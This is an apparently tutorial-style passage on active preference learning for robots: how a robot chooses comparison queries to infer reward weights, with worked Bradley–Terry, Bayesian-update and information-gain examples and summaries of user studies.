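# Active query design for inferring reward weights from human feedback

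## Reward weights, human answers and the robot's belief

In active query design, a robot or other learning agent chooses which questions to ask a person about how a task should be done. The robot uses the answers to estimate a reward function, which scores each possible way of doing the task, with higher scores for the ways the person prefers. In most of this work, the score is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as speed or distance from people, and the weights are unknown. People have limited time and patience, so the robot tries to ask the questions that will be most informative about the weights.

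Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. How far it should stay from obstacles, how fast it should move and whether it should take precautions against dropping a plate all depend on the user, so an engineer cannot settle these choices at the factory.

### Why ask, when the person could show?

A person can convey a reward by demonstrating the task, either guiding the robot's arm by hand or steering it remotely. Learning from such data is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, and it infers a reward that would explain what the person did. The method depends on the demonstration being close to what the person wants, which may not be the case for several reasons.

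The simplest reason a demonstration can mislead a robot is that robots are hard to steer. An arm may have seven joints, and coordinating them along a good path takes skill. People with severe motor impairments may have to control the arm by sipping and puffing on a tube, which moves it in one dimension at a time. A user who wants a diagonal motion then has to move the arm across and then up. Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning* that a robot that copies this stepped path has learned the limits of the tube, not the motion the user wanted. Their algorithm merges the steps into a single motion. It leaves the same path unchanged if the user had a two-dimensional joystick, because that user could have moved diagonally and chose not to.

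A teacher can also demonstrate some aspects of a task carefully and others carelessly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, imagine someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen. The teacher keeps the knife well clear of the hot stove but not consistently clear of every person. Because attention is limited, the robot cannot easily tell whether the teacher overlooked something or doesn't care about it. It does have some statistical evidence to use, since according to the group's earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the aspects a teacher attends to vary little from one demonstration to the next, while the neglected ones vary widely.

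Even when a demonstration is easy to give and the person is attentive, it may not show what they want. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 people drive in a simulator. At a later session the same people rode as passengers in simulated cars with four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and, without their knowing it, their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one driving task. On the whole they wanted a more defensive car than their own driving would have taught it to be, though on one task the difference was reversed. They tended to like the style they thought was theirs (the correlation was 0.86), but on each task 46 to 67 per cent of them identified the wrong one. The study is good evidence that people's driving can differ from the driving they prefer, but weak evidence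 of how much, because the group was small and mostly students, and the simulator did not move. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes a related tendency for people to be consistently cautious or consistently bold in risky situations, even where that serves them badly.

Few people can give a robot's motion a precise numerical score, such as 6.2 rather than 7.1, but most can watch two motions and say which they prefer. A question that asks for this preference is called a comparison query, and it takes little effort to answer. Merker and colleagues gave a standard workload questionnaire to people who answered comparison queries and compared the results with those of a separate group who had taught a robot by physically guiding it. Each group had 12 people. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparison queries and 31.7 for physical guidance. Overall workload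 was also lower for comparison queries, at 17.4 against 24.2, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in groups so small. Comparison queries therefore clearly reduce physical effort, but whether they also reduce mental effort remains open.

A choice between two options gives a robot less information than a demonstration. A demonstration records a whole path, while a choice conveys at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a robot that learns from comparisons has good reason to select them carefully.

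### Features and weights

A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, such as a robot arm's path from start to goal. A feature is a measurable aspect of it. In one of Merker and colleagues' simulated tasks an arm carries a cup of coffee, and the features that matter are its distance from a laptop, its height above the table, its distance from a person and how upright the cup stays. Adding up each feature along the trajectory gives a list of totals, Φ. The reward weights, w, are a list of the same length, and the reward is

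R = w·Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w_dΦ_d

where d is the number of features. A large positive weight means that the person wants much of that feature, a negative weight means that they want to avoid it, and a zero means that they do not care. (Papers in the field also write the weights as θ or ω.)

This formula rests on two assumptions. The first, that each extra unit of a feature adds the same amount of reward, is often false. For example, drifting a metre from the centre of a lane is not simply ten times as bad as drifting ten centimetres. Designers handle this by building the nonlinearity into the feature. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) uses a lane-keeping feature that falls off exponentially with distance from the centre. The second assumption, that someone has listed all the relevant features beforehand, is harder to work around, because the robot can't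 learn a weight for a missing feature no matter how many answers it gets.

A small example will serve from here on. A carrying robot has two features, smoothness and speed, and for simplicity only two weight vectors are possible. Under H1 = (2, 1) the person cares twice as much about smoothness as about speed. Under H2 = (1, 2) it is the other way round. The robot has no reason to favour either, so each starts with probability 0.5. It shows the person two trajectories. Option A is smoother by one unit and option B is faster by one unit, so the difference in their features is

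ΔΦ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) = (1, −1).

Under H1, option A has a higher reward than B by 2×1 + 1×(−1) = 1 unit. Under H2, the difference is 1×1 + 2×(−1) = −1, so B has the higher reward. The comparison depends only on the difference ΔΦ, so if both trajectories had a third feature in equal amounts, it would cancel and the answer would give no information about its weight.

### A model of noisy answers

If people never made mistakes, the answer "A" would prove H1. They do make mistakes, mostly when the options are close, and the robot needs an answer model to say how often. The standard one for comparisons gives each option a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. For two options this reduces to

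P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β w·ΔΦ)).

Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The odds of choosing A over B are exp(β w·ΔΦ), so every extra unit of reward in A's favour multiplies the odds by the same factor.

The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the reward has no effect, and both options have probability one half. At moderate values the person usually picks the better option, and does so more reliably when the gap in reward is larger. In the example with β = 1, someone whose weights are H1 chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731, and so picks the option they like less about 27 times in 100. That error rate falls to about 12 in 100 with β = 2, and to less than 1 in 100 with β = 5. As β goes to infinity the error rate goes to zero, though exactly tied options still have probability one half each. Basu and colleagues use the infinite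 case to simulate a perfect user. Assuming that a real user is perfect is risky, because a single mistake would permanently rule out the true weights.

The formula contains β and w only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. Therefore, no number of comparisons can distinguish someone with strong preferences and unsteady answers from someone with mild preferences and steady ones. Comparisons can reveal the direction of w, meaning the relative importance of the features, and the overall size of the product.

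For this reason researchers often normalise w. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) note that multiplying w by any positive number leaves all true preferences unchanged, and they restrict its length to at most 1. This upper limit leaves some ambiguity because, with β held constant, a very short w still describes a person who answers almost at random, so the length still affects the noise level. Setting the length to exactly 1 is cleaner, because β alone then determines the noise level. H1 and H2 both have length √5, or about 2.24, because I kept their weights as whole numbers to make the sums easy. Shrinking both to length 1 and raising β from 1 to 2.24 would give identical answers throughout.

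### Updating the belief

The robot's belief, b(w), is a probability distribution over possible weights. When the person gives answer a to query q, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

b′(w) ∝ b(w) × P(a | w, q).

The robot multiplies the current probability of each candidate w by the probability of the person's answer under that w, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the person answers "A" and β = 1. That answer has probability 0.731 under H1 and 0.269 under H2. The products are 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.366 and 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.134, which add up to 0.5. Dividing by that total raises the probability of H1 from 0.5 to 0.731. The answer "B" would have lowered it to 0.269.

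The assumed β determines how far an answer moves the robot's belief. The same answer "A" would leave the probability of H1 at 0.5 if β = 0 and raise it to 0.993 if β = 5. A robot will become too confident too soon if it overestimates the person's reliability, and will ask more questions than it needs to if it underestimates it.

Real tasks have a continuum of possible weights, so the belief no longer fits in a two-line table. Programs usually approximate it with a large set of sample vectors, drawn so that more likely weights appear more often. The designer must also choose a starting belief. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts with all weights in the permitted range equally likely. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) starts with a few demonstrations, which have their own rationality coefficient,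 and refines the resulting belief with comparisons. Errors in the demonstrations carry over into that belief, so Merker and colleagues first flatten the belief about any feature the teacher seems to have neglected.

### Several answers in a row

Suppose the robot now shows a different pair of trajectories with the same ΔΦ, and the person again prefers the smoother one. The robot multiplies its beliefs by 0.731 and 0.269 again, and the probability of H1 rises to 0.881. If the person had chosen the faster one instead, the two answers would have cancelled out and the probability of H1 would have returned to 0.5.

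Multiplying answers together like this rests on an assumption, conditional independence given the reward: to someone who already knew w, one answer would say nothing further about another. In symbols,

P(a₁, a₂ | w, q₁, q₂) = P(a₁ | w, q₁) × P(a₂ | w, q₂).

If one of two cheap thermometers in a room reads high, the other probably will too, because both respond to the same air temperature. But once someone knows that temperature, the first reading no longer helps them guess the second, because each thermometer has its own random error.

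The two thermometer readings are not independent in the plain sense, because the first helps someone who doesn't know the room's temperature predict the second. The same is true of the person's answers when the robot doesn't know w. Before any answer, the robot gives the smoother option in the second pair a probability of 0.5. After one "A", that probability rises to 0.731 × 0.731 + 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.607, because the first answer changes the robot's belief about w, which it uses to predict the second answer. If the answers were independent in the plain sense, the probability would stay at 0.5, and the first answer would not help the robot predict the person.

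Most work in the field adopts the conditional independence assumption in a single sentence. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) states it for successive comparisons. Bıyık, Losey and their co-authors explain that each response is assumed to depend only on the current query and the reward weights. In practice, people also get tired, misread what the robot means by "smooth", or remember their last answer and try to be consistent with it. The errors in their answers are then correlated, and a robot that multiplies the likelihoods of those answers counts the same mistake twice and becomes overconfident. A stricter form of the assumption appears when a single question has several answer parts.

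### The loop and where it came from

The robot starts with a belief about the reward weights w. It scores a set of candidate queries by how much it expects their answers to reduce its uncertainty about w, asks the highest-scoring one, and updates its belief based on the reply. It repeats these steps with the new belief until it reaches its question limit or no remaining question is worth the person's effort. The robot looks only one question ahead because planning the best entire sequence is NP-hard, which in practice makes it too slow to do exactly.

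*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its usual form in robotics. Earlier preference-elicitation algorithms already chose each question to shrink the set of weights consistent with previous answers as much as possible, and by 2012 other researchers were training learning agents on pairwise comparisons. Sadigh and colleagues worked with continuous motion. Their program generated pairs of trajectories that obeyed the vehicle's physics, with other moving cars on the road, and selected pairs by how much of the belief an answer would eliminate. In simulated driving, it converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate them. A user study followed.

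Newer algorithms keep the same loop but change its components. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents an algorithm for reward models with too many parameters to maintain a belief over all of them directly. The algorithm first fits the model to an initial batch of answers and records the path the parameters take during fitting. It extracts a smaller set of directions from that path and places a bell-shaped belief over those directions alone. It then repeatedly computes a query, gets the person's label and updates the belief until the budget of questions runs out.

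## Choosing the form of question when one answer is wanted

Before a robot can rank candidate queries, its designer has to choose their form, which is what the person sees and which answers they can give. Each form needs its own model of how people answer. A richer answer can give the robot more information, but it usually takes the person more effort and relies on a more detailed model.

### Picking the best trajectory

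In a strict comparison, the person sees two trajectories and must answer "A" or "B". The answer is modeled with the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section. Almost anyone can answer such a question, but someone who sees no difference between the options has to guess. If β is about right, the guess hardly changes the robot's belief, because the formula gives nearly equal probabilities to nearly equal options, but the robot has still used up a question.

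The robot can also show K trajectories and ask for the best one. The person then picks trajectory k with probability

P(a = k | w, q) = exp(β w·Φ_k) / [exp(β w·Φ₁) + … + exp(β w·Φ_K)]

where Φ_k is the list of feature totals for trajectory k. With K = 2 this is the comparison formula again. An answer carries at most log₂K bits, which is 1 bit for two options, 1.58 for three and 2.32 for five. But five motions take longer to watch than two, and the person has to remember all of them to give one answer. That answer also leaves out how the four losers compare with one another. In simulated driving and spacecraft landing, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, found that ranking three trajectories taught the robot as much as picking the best of five.

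The formula can go wrong when two of the options are nearly the same. Suppose the carrying robot from the previous section shows the smoother option A twice, alongside the faster option B. For someone with weights H1 and β = 1, the formula lowers the probability of choosing B from 0.269 to 0.155. A real person would probably notice the duplicate and choose B as often as before. The robot would then read too much into the answer "B", raising the probability of H2 to 0.788 when 0.731 would be right. With more than two options, it therefore matters that they are all distinct.

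### Allowing "about equal"

In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal". Their model, adapted from a 1977 paper on thresholds of indifference, includes a number δ for the smallest difference the person can perceive. If x = β w·ΔΦ is the scaled reward gap in favour of A, the three probabilities are

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(δ − x))

P(B) = 1/(1 + exp(δ + x))

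P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

If δ = 0, then exp(2δ) = 1 and the third probability is zero. The first becomes 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is the strict model. The person says "about equal" more often as δ grows, and picks the better option half the time when the gap x equals δ.

In the running example with β = 1 and δ = 1, someone with weights H1 answers "A" with probability 0.5, "about equal" with probability 0.381 and "B" with probability 0.119. A definite answer is stronger evidence than it is in a forced choice, because some people who would have guessed can say "about equal" instead. "A" raises the probability of H1 from 0.5 to 0.807, compared with 0.731 in a forced choice. "About equal" doesn't change the probability of H1, since H1 and H2 make that reply equally likely. It would favour a third candidate such as (1, 1), under which the options are tied and the reply has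 probability 0.462.

In simulations of four tasks, the extra answer consistently reduced the number of wrong replies. The paper's user studies offered only strict choices, so this effect has not been tested with people. The right δ varies between people, but the robot can estimate it along with w. The extra answer is harder to extend beyond two trajectories, because the person would also have to say which of them seem equal.

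### Saying how much better

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replace the buttons with a slider. A position of 1 means a strong preference for A, −1 a strong preference for B, and 0 no preference. A person who made no errors would set it at

s = w·ΔΦ / (α G(w)), cut off at −1 and 1.

G(w) is the largest reward gap between any two available trajectories for someone with weights w. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily the person pushes the slider to the end. At α = 0.5, they do so for any gap at least half as large as the maximum. The robot estimates α along with w. The full model then adds bell-shaped noise and rounds the answer to the nearest mark on the slider. A slider with three marks is a comparison with an "about equal" option.

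Suppose that smoothness and speed can each vary by at most one unit. Someone with weights H1 = (2, 1) has a largest possible gap of 3, so at α = 1 the one-unit gap between A and B puts the slider at 0.33. Someone with weights (3, 0), who doesn't care about speed, has the same largest gap but puts the slider at 1. Both people prefer A, so the slider distinguishes them but an error-free comparison could not. The slider still cannot determine the overall size of w, because doubling every weight doubles both the gap and G(w).

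Wilde and colleagues tested this in a simulated driving task with ten features, over 284 runs of 20 questions for each method. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. When they chose questions by information gain, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about w, final alignment was 0.77 for comparisons with an "about equal" option and 0.86 for sliders (an appendix table gives 0.79 and 0.90). When they chose questions at random, it was 0.64 and 0.75. Sliders improved the robot's behaviour much less than its estimate of w. With information gain, the weights learned from comparisons produced trajectories worth 97 per cent of the best possible reward, and sliders raised this to about 100 per cent.

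Studies with people had similar results. In one, 14 people taught a robot to serve a drink, answering ten questions of each kind. The robot predicted their later answers much better after sliders, with a log-likelihood of −28.8 against −46.0 (closer to zero is better). But the participants rated the final trajectory 4.5 out of 5 after sliders and 4.2 after comparisons, a difference that could easily be chance. They found sliders harder to use (3.6 for ease, against 4.6) and no more expressive. The later answers were slider positions, which might have favoured the slider. However, sliders also did better when Wilde and colleagues reanalysed data from a separate group of 18 people using a mixture of both kinds of answer.

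The answers were also noisy. A pilot with three people suggested a standard deviation of 0.35 on a slider only 2 units long. Wilde and colleagues suspect that a bell-shaped distribution may be the wrong model for this noise.

### Asking a designer about reward functions

An engineer who writes the reward function by hand can answer a different kind of question. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is building an agent to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Among the flights she tests the agent on, the best for her is a $7 nonstop flight. At first she tells the agent only to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights,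 so when the agent is given a new set of flights, it buys a cheap overnight one.

Alice's final reward function shows that the $7 flight was the best in the test, but it reveals little about how she would rank the others. The agent therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would select the $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but picks the second function, because avoiding an overnight flight is worth $3 to her and the daytime fare is only $2 higher. The agent can infer the missing penalty from this choice.

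The answer model is again the best-of-K formula, but Φ_k is now the average feature totals of the behaviour that reward function k produces in the training environment. Alice can judge this behaviour instead of judging whether the numbers in a reward function look right. Each option is also the best behaviour under some reward function, so it tends to be easier to understand than a random motion. In another version of the question, the designer adjusts one or a few weights while the agent holds the others fixed.

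In simulations with 20 features, Mindermann and colleagues measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned weights instead of the true ones. One experiment compared questions offering small, randomly chosen sets of reward functions with questions offering all 10,000. The small sets gave lower regret after as few as five questions. The agent learned more from larger sets at first, but smaller sets eventually did better because they forced choices between second-rate behaviours. Choosing the sets actively helped further. The agent could learn a true reward that included interactions between features even when the questions offered only simple weighted sums of features.

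The experiments used only simulated designers and assumed that people judge large sets as accurately as small ones. This assumption probably makes large sets look more effective than they would be with real designers. Whatever questions it asks, the agent also cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment.

### One demonstration, then comparisons

A person who can demonstrate the task, even roughly, can save the robot many questions. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, starts with one or more demonstrations and then asks comparison queries. After one demonstration with feature totals Φ_D, the robot's belief is

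b₀(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β_D w·Φ_D)

where P(w) is the belief before the demonstration and β_D is the demonstration's own rationality coefficient. A low β_D, such as the 0.02 used in most of the experiments, allows for clumsy steering. The formula is a simplification, because a complete model would divide by the sum of the same exponential over every trajectory the person could have shown, and that sum also depends on w.

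Palan and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks, with eight runs for each condition. One demonstration followed by 10 comparisons gave the same alignment as 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in spacecraft landing and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. The figures of 30 and 35 are less certain because the paper describes runs of only 25 questions and does not explain how it obtained them, but the overall reduction in comparisons is still large.

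More demonstrations did not always help. In the reaching task, three gave worse results than one, though better than none. Good demonstrations are hard to produce in this task, and Palan and colleagues think the extra ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights. More recently, Merker and colleagues have addressed this problem by flattening the belief about neglected features.

In a later, longer journal paper, Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should always come before questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that already has it can choose better questions. This argument holds for a single comparison. For several, it assumes that questions chosen one at a time after the demonstration are together at least as informative as any sequence chosen without it, which need not be true. In simulations of four tasks, with 100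 runs each, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

Fifteen people then tried DemPref on a real Fetch robot with a seven-jointed arm. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations alone and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought DemPref trained the robot better, and they preferred using it (p = 0.02 for both). With demonstrations alone, the robot often learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that it never reached for its goal. However, participants did not find DemPref easier, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the robot to generate each question.

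A demonstration can also be useful after the first update. In a variant that Palan and colleagues tested in simulation, the robot shows the demonstration alongside two new trajectories and asks the person to rank all three. The top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This guarantees at least one reasonable option each time, and it helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the landing task with a poor demonstration, 10 of these questions achieved about as much as 20 ordinary comparisons.

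### Putting the forms on one scale

DemPref fixes the order of the forms in advance. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, let the robot choose the form of each question as it learns. Their algorithm treats every answer as a statement that the person accepts some trajectories over others:

P(a | w, q) = (sum of exp(β w·Φ) over accepted trajectories) / (the same sum over accepted and rejected trajectories).

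The forms differ only in which trajectories go into the two groups.

| Form | What the person does | Accepted | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task | The demonstration | Every other trajectory | 20 |
| Correction | Improves one trajectory | The improved version | The original | 15 |
| Comparison | Chooses one of two | The chosen trajectory | The other one | 10 |
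| Binary judgement: yes | Approves one trajectory | The one shown | Every other trajectory | 5 |
| Binary judgement: no | Disapproves of one trajectory | Every other trajectory | The one shown | 5 |

Because all the answers share one formula, the robot can directly compare the information gain of the best question in each form. It calculates these gains using a random sample of trajectories, since it cannot list them all. It then divides each gain by the logarithm of the form's cost and asks the question with the highest score. A demonstration has four times the cost of a binary judgement, but taking the logarithm makes its divisor only 1.86 times as large. The robot therefore chooses a binary judgement over a demonstration only if the judgement offers at least 54 per cent of the demonstration's information. Dividing by the cost itself would lower that threshold to 25 per cent.

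Fitzgerald and colleagues ran the algorithm for 20 questions in four simulated tasks, with four or eight unknown weights. In three of the tasks, when they ignored costs, the algorithm chose one demonstration and then almost only comparisons. DemPref uses the same order, but here no one specified it. In the fourth task, where demonstrations were unavailable, the algorithm chose corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then switched to comparisons. When they included costs, it chose many more binary judgements.

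Averaged over the tasks, it learned more accurate weights than both DemPref with three demonstrations and robots that used only one form of question. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same state, because a second demonstration from the same state is usually almost identical to the first and adds little information.

These results depend on a simulated teacher who never made a mistake, and on using the same high rationality coefficient, β = 20, for every form. With real people, the effect of an error differs between forms. A slightly clumsy demonstration is still roughly right, but a mistaken "yes" means the opposite of what the person intended. The model also treats "yes" as meaning that the trajectory shown beats all others, while a person may mean only that it is good enough. The algorithm therefore probably overrates binary judgements. The values used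 for the time and effort each form takes were also illustrative, so a designer would need to measure them with the actual users.

### Matching the form to the user

None of these experiments gave all the forms of question to the same people, so choosing between them partly requires judgement. If the person can steer the robot reasonably well, the evidence best supports one demonstration followed by comparisons. Otherwise, comparisons alone are a sensible default, with an "about equal" button so the person isn't forced to guess. Showing more than two options makes sense when the motions are short or the person can view them side by side.

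A slider is worth the extra effort when the robot has to predict how the person would rank imperfect options, as it does when obstacles often rule out the best one. If the robot only has to find one good trajectory, the slider's advantage is small. Corrections work only if the user can see what is wrong with a motion and physically adjust it. Binary judgements suit people who can spare only a moment, provided the robot allows for mistaken answers. Questions about reward functions are best kept for engineers who can view the behaviour each function produces in a simulator.

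## Scoring a candidate question

After the designer chooses a form of question, the robot must choose which question of that form to ask. It may have many candidates. In the simulations for *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues gave it 500,000 randomly generated pairs of trajectories. The robot ranks the candidates with a selection criterion, a score it can calculate before the person answers.

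To calculate the score, the robot has to predict the answer. It doesn't know w, so it averages the answer model over its belief:

P(a | q) = Σ_w b(w) × P(a | w, q).

In the running example, where A is the smoother option and B the faster one, the answer "A" has probability 0.731 under H1 and 0.269 under H2. The robot therefore predicts "A" with probability 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.5.

### Volume removal

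Sadigh and colleagues scored questions by volume removal, the amount of belief that the answer should eliminate. In the Bayes' rule update, the candidates' probabilities add up to only P(a | q) until the robot rescales them. Volume removal ignores the rescaling, so it counts answer a as removing 1 − P(a | q) of the belief. Weighting the loss from each answer by that answer's probability gives the score:

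V(q) = Σ_a P(a | q) × [1 − P(a | q)] = 1 − Σ_a P(a | q)².

A question scores close to zero if the robot can already predict the answer. The score V is highest when all K possible answers are equally likely. Each squared probability is then 1/K², the K squares add up to 1/K, and V = 1 − 1/K. For a comparison query, K = 2 and the maximum is 0.5.

Trying to split the possibilities evenly can select a pointless question, because its answers can also be equally likely. Suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice. The difference ΔΦ is zero, so the answer model gives both replies a probability of 0.5 whatever the weights, and V = 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest score any comparison can get. Either answer removes half of the belief, but it halves the probabilities of H1 and H2 alike, so rescaling returns both to 0.5 and the robot learns nothing. The smoother-versus-faster pair would teach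 the robot something, but it also scores 0.5.

Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that identical options always reach the maximum. One line of their proof, repeated in their 2020 journal paper, squares the answer probabilities before averaging over the belief, but the definition requires averaging first, as in the form above. Squaring first would give the smoother-versus-faster pair 0.393 instead of 0.5. The theorem is still true because identical options reach the maximum either way.

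Volume removal also gives high scores to pairs of options that are almost identical. The 2019 paper gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second considered equally likely. The question that best halves this range is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could answer. The criterion has worked in practice because search programs often miss the highest-scoring pair and settle on another that happens to be more useful, but a designer cannot rely on this. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) reports that volume removal often got stuck in its tests.

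An "about equal" button partly fixes the problem. With δ = 1, the value in Bıyık and colleagues' experiments, the identical pair scores 0.642, below the smoother-versus-faster pair's 0.663. But if δ is about 0.69, a person who sees two identical trajectories gives each of the three answers with probability 1/3, and the identical pair again gets the highest possible score.

### Information gain

Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

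H(b) = −Σ_w b(w) × log₂ b(w).

Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. If b_a is the robot's belief after answer a, the information gain of question q is

I(q) = H(b) − Σ_a P(a | q) × H(b_a).

In the running example, the belief starts with an entropy of 1 bit. Either answer to the smoother-versus-faster question leaves one candidate with probability 0.731 and the other with 0.269, which lowers the entropy to 0.840 bits. The information gain is therefore 1 − 0.840 = 0.160 bits. For the identical pair, neither answer changes the belief, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

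An equivalent formula uses the entropy of the answer instead:

I(q) = H(a | q) − Σ_w b(w) × H(a | w, q).

H(a | q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The term after the minus sign is the person's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew the weights. For the smoother-versus-faster pair, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit because it gives the two answers even odds. Someone with known weights answers with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, which is 0.840 bits of uncertainty, so the difference is again 0.160. For the identical pair, both terms are 1 bit, so the difference is 0. The best questions have answers that the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

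The two formulas agree because of Bayes' rule, which can be rearranged as

b_a(w) / b(w) = P(a | w, q) / P(a | q).

Both formulas equal the average logarithm of this ratio over all weights and answers:

I(q) = Σ_w Σ_a b(w) × P(a | w, q) × log₂ [P(a | w, q) / P(a | q)].

Splitting the logarithm into a difference gives the two answer entropies. Putting b_a(w) / b(w) in the brackets before splitting gives the two belief entropies. The version with answer entropies is easier to compute because it doesn't require a new belief for every possible answer.

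When the weights are continuous, the robot draws M sample vectors from its belief and calculates

I(q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_a Σ_w P(a | w, q) × log₂ [M × P(a | w, q) / Σ_w′ P(a | w′, q)]

where w and w′ both run over the samples. Dividing the sum over w′ by M gives the average probability of answer a, so the fraction in brackets compares the answer's probability under one sample with its average over all of them. If these are equal, the logarithm is zero and the answer is no evidence for or against that w. The factor P(a | w, q) gives more influence to answers that a person with weights w would often give, and 1/M averages over the samples. With H1 and H2 as the only samples, the answer "A" contributes 0.401 for H1 and −0.241 for H2, or 0.160 in total. The answer "B" contributes another 0.160, and dividing the sum by 2 gives 0.160 bits.

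The table compares the two scores for four pairs of trajectories, with β = 1.

| Pair shown | ΔΦ | P(A) under H1 | P(A) under H2 | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A smoother, B faster, by one unit | (1, −1) | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| A smoother, B faster, by two units | (2, −2) | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.473 |
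| A both smoother and faster | (1, 1) | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.090 | 0 |

Volume removal does not distinguish between the first three pairs. Information gain almost triples when the one-unit differences become two-unit differences, because the person then answers more reliably. The last pair is the easiest to answer but useless, because people with either set of weights prefer A.

Both scores take about the same computing time, but information gain depends more on having the right answer model. If the robot assumed β = 5 for a person whose true β is 1, it would expect 0.942 bits from the one-unit pair instead of 0.160, and would ask hard questions, mistaking them for easy ones.

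### Tests in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria in four simulated tasks: a mathematical system with six state variables, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a machine that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches among obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors and simulated a noisy person with each one. The robot learned more accurate weights with information gain from the same number of questions in all four tasks, with or without an "about equal" button. The same was true in the three tasks where they let the robot design trajectories freely instead of choosing from the list of 500,000.

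The simulated people made fewer mistakes on the information-gain questions than on the volume-removal questions, especially early on. But they made only slightly fewer than on questions chosen at random, so much of the difference between the two methods comes from volume removal choosing unusually hard questions.

The group then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each criterion in random order, without knowing which criterion had produced each question. They rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, significantly more than information gain did in driving and tossing.

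At the end of those two tasks, each participant compared the best trajectory under the weights learned with information gain against the best one under the weights learned with volume removal. On average, they preferred the information-gain trajectory (p < 0.05). The group left the real arm out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too much computation.

This is good evidence that information gain works better than volume removal with people as well as in simulation. It does not show how much active selection helps, because no participants answered randomly chosen questions. Participants also ranked the features by importance beforehand, to make their preferences more consistent, so their answers may have fitted the model better than a typical user's would.

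Information gain is still widely used. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* applies it to neural-network reward models. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) keeps the criterion but lets the robot vary the environment as well as the trajectories to find questions with higher scores. With 10 simulated users, this reduced the error in the learned reward by 84 per cent in a grid world and 97 per cent on street maps, compared with the best alternative. But it made little difference to what the robot did, as the share of correct actions rose by only 5 percentage points in the grid world and 1 on the maps, where it had started at about 90 per cent.

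### Learning the weights or learning what to do

Information gain counts all reductions in uncertainty about w equally, but users care about the robot's behaviour, and many different weights can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the carrying robot can only choose between A and B. It should choose A whether the person's weights are (2, 1) or (3, 0). A question that distinguishes these two candidates would still have positive information gain, even though answering it would waste the person's time.

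Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) showed in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* that many weight vectors produce nearly the same behavior in simulated driving. They compared 3,000 random weight vectors with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over the whole range, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters.

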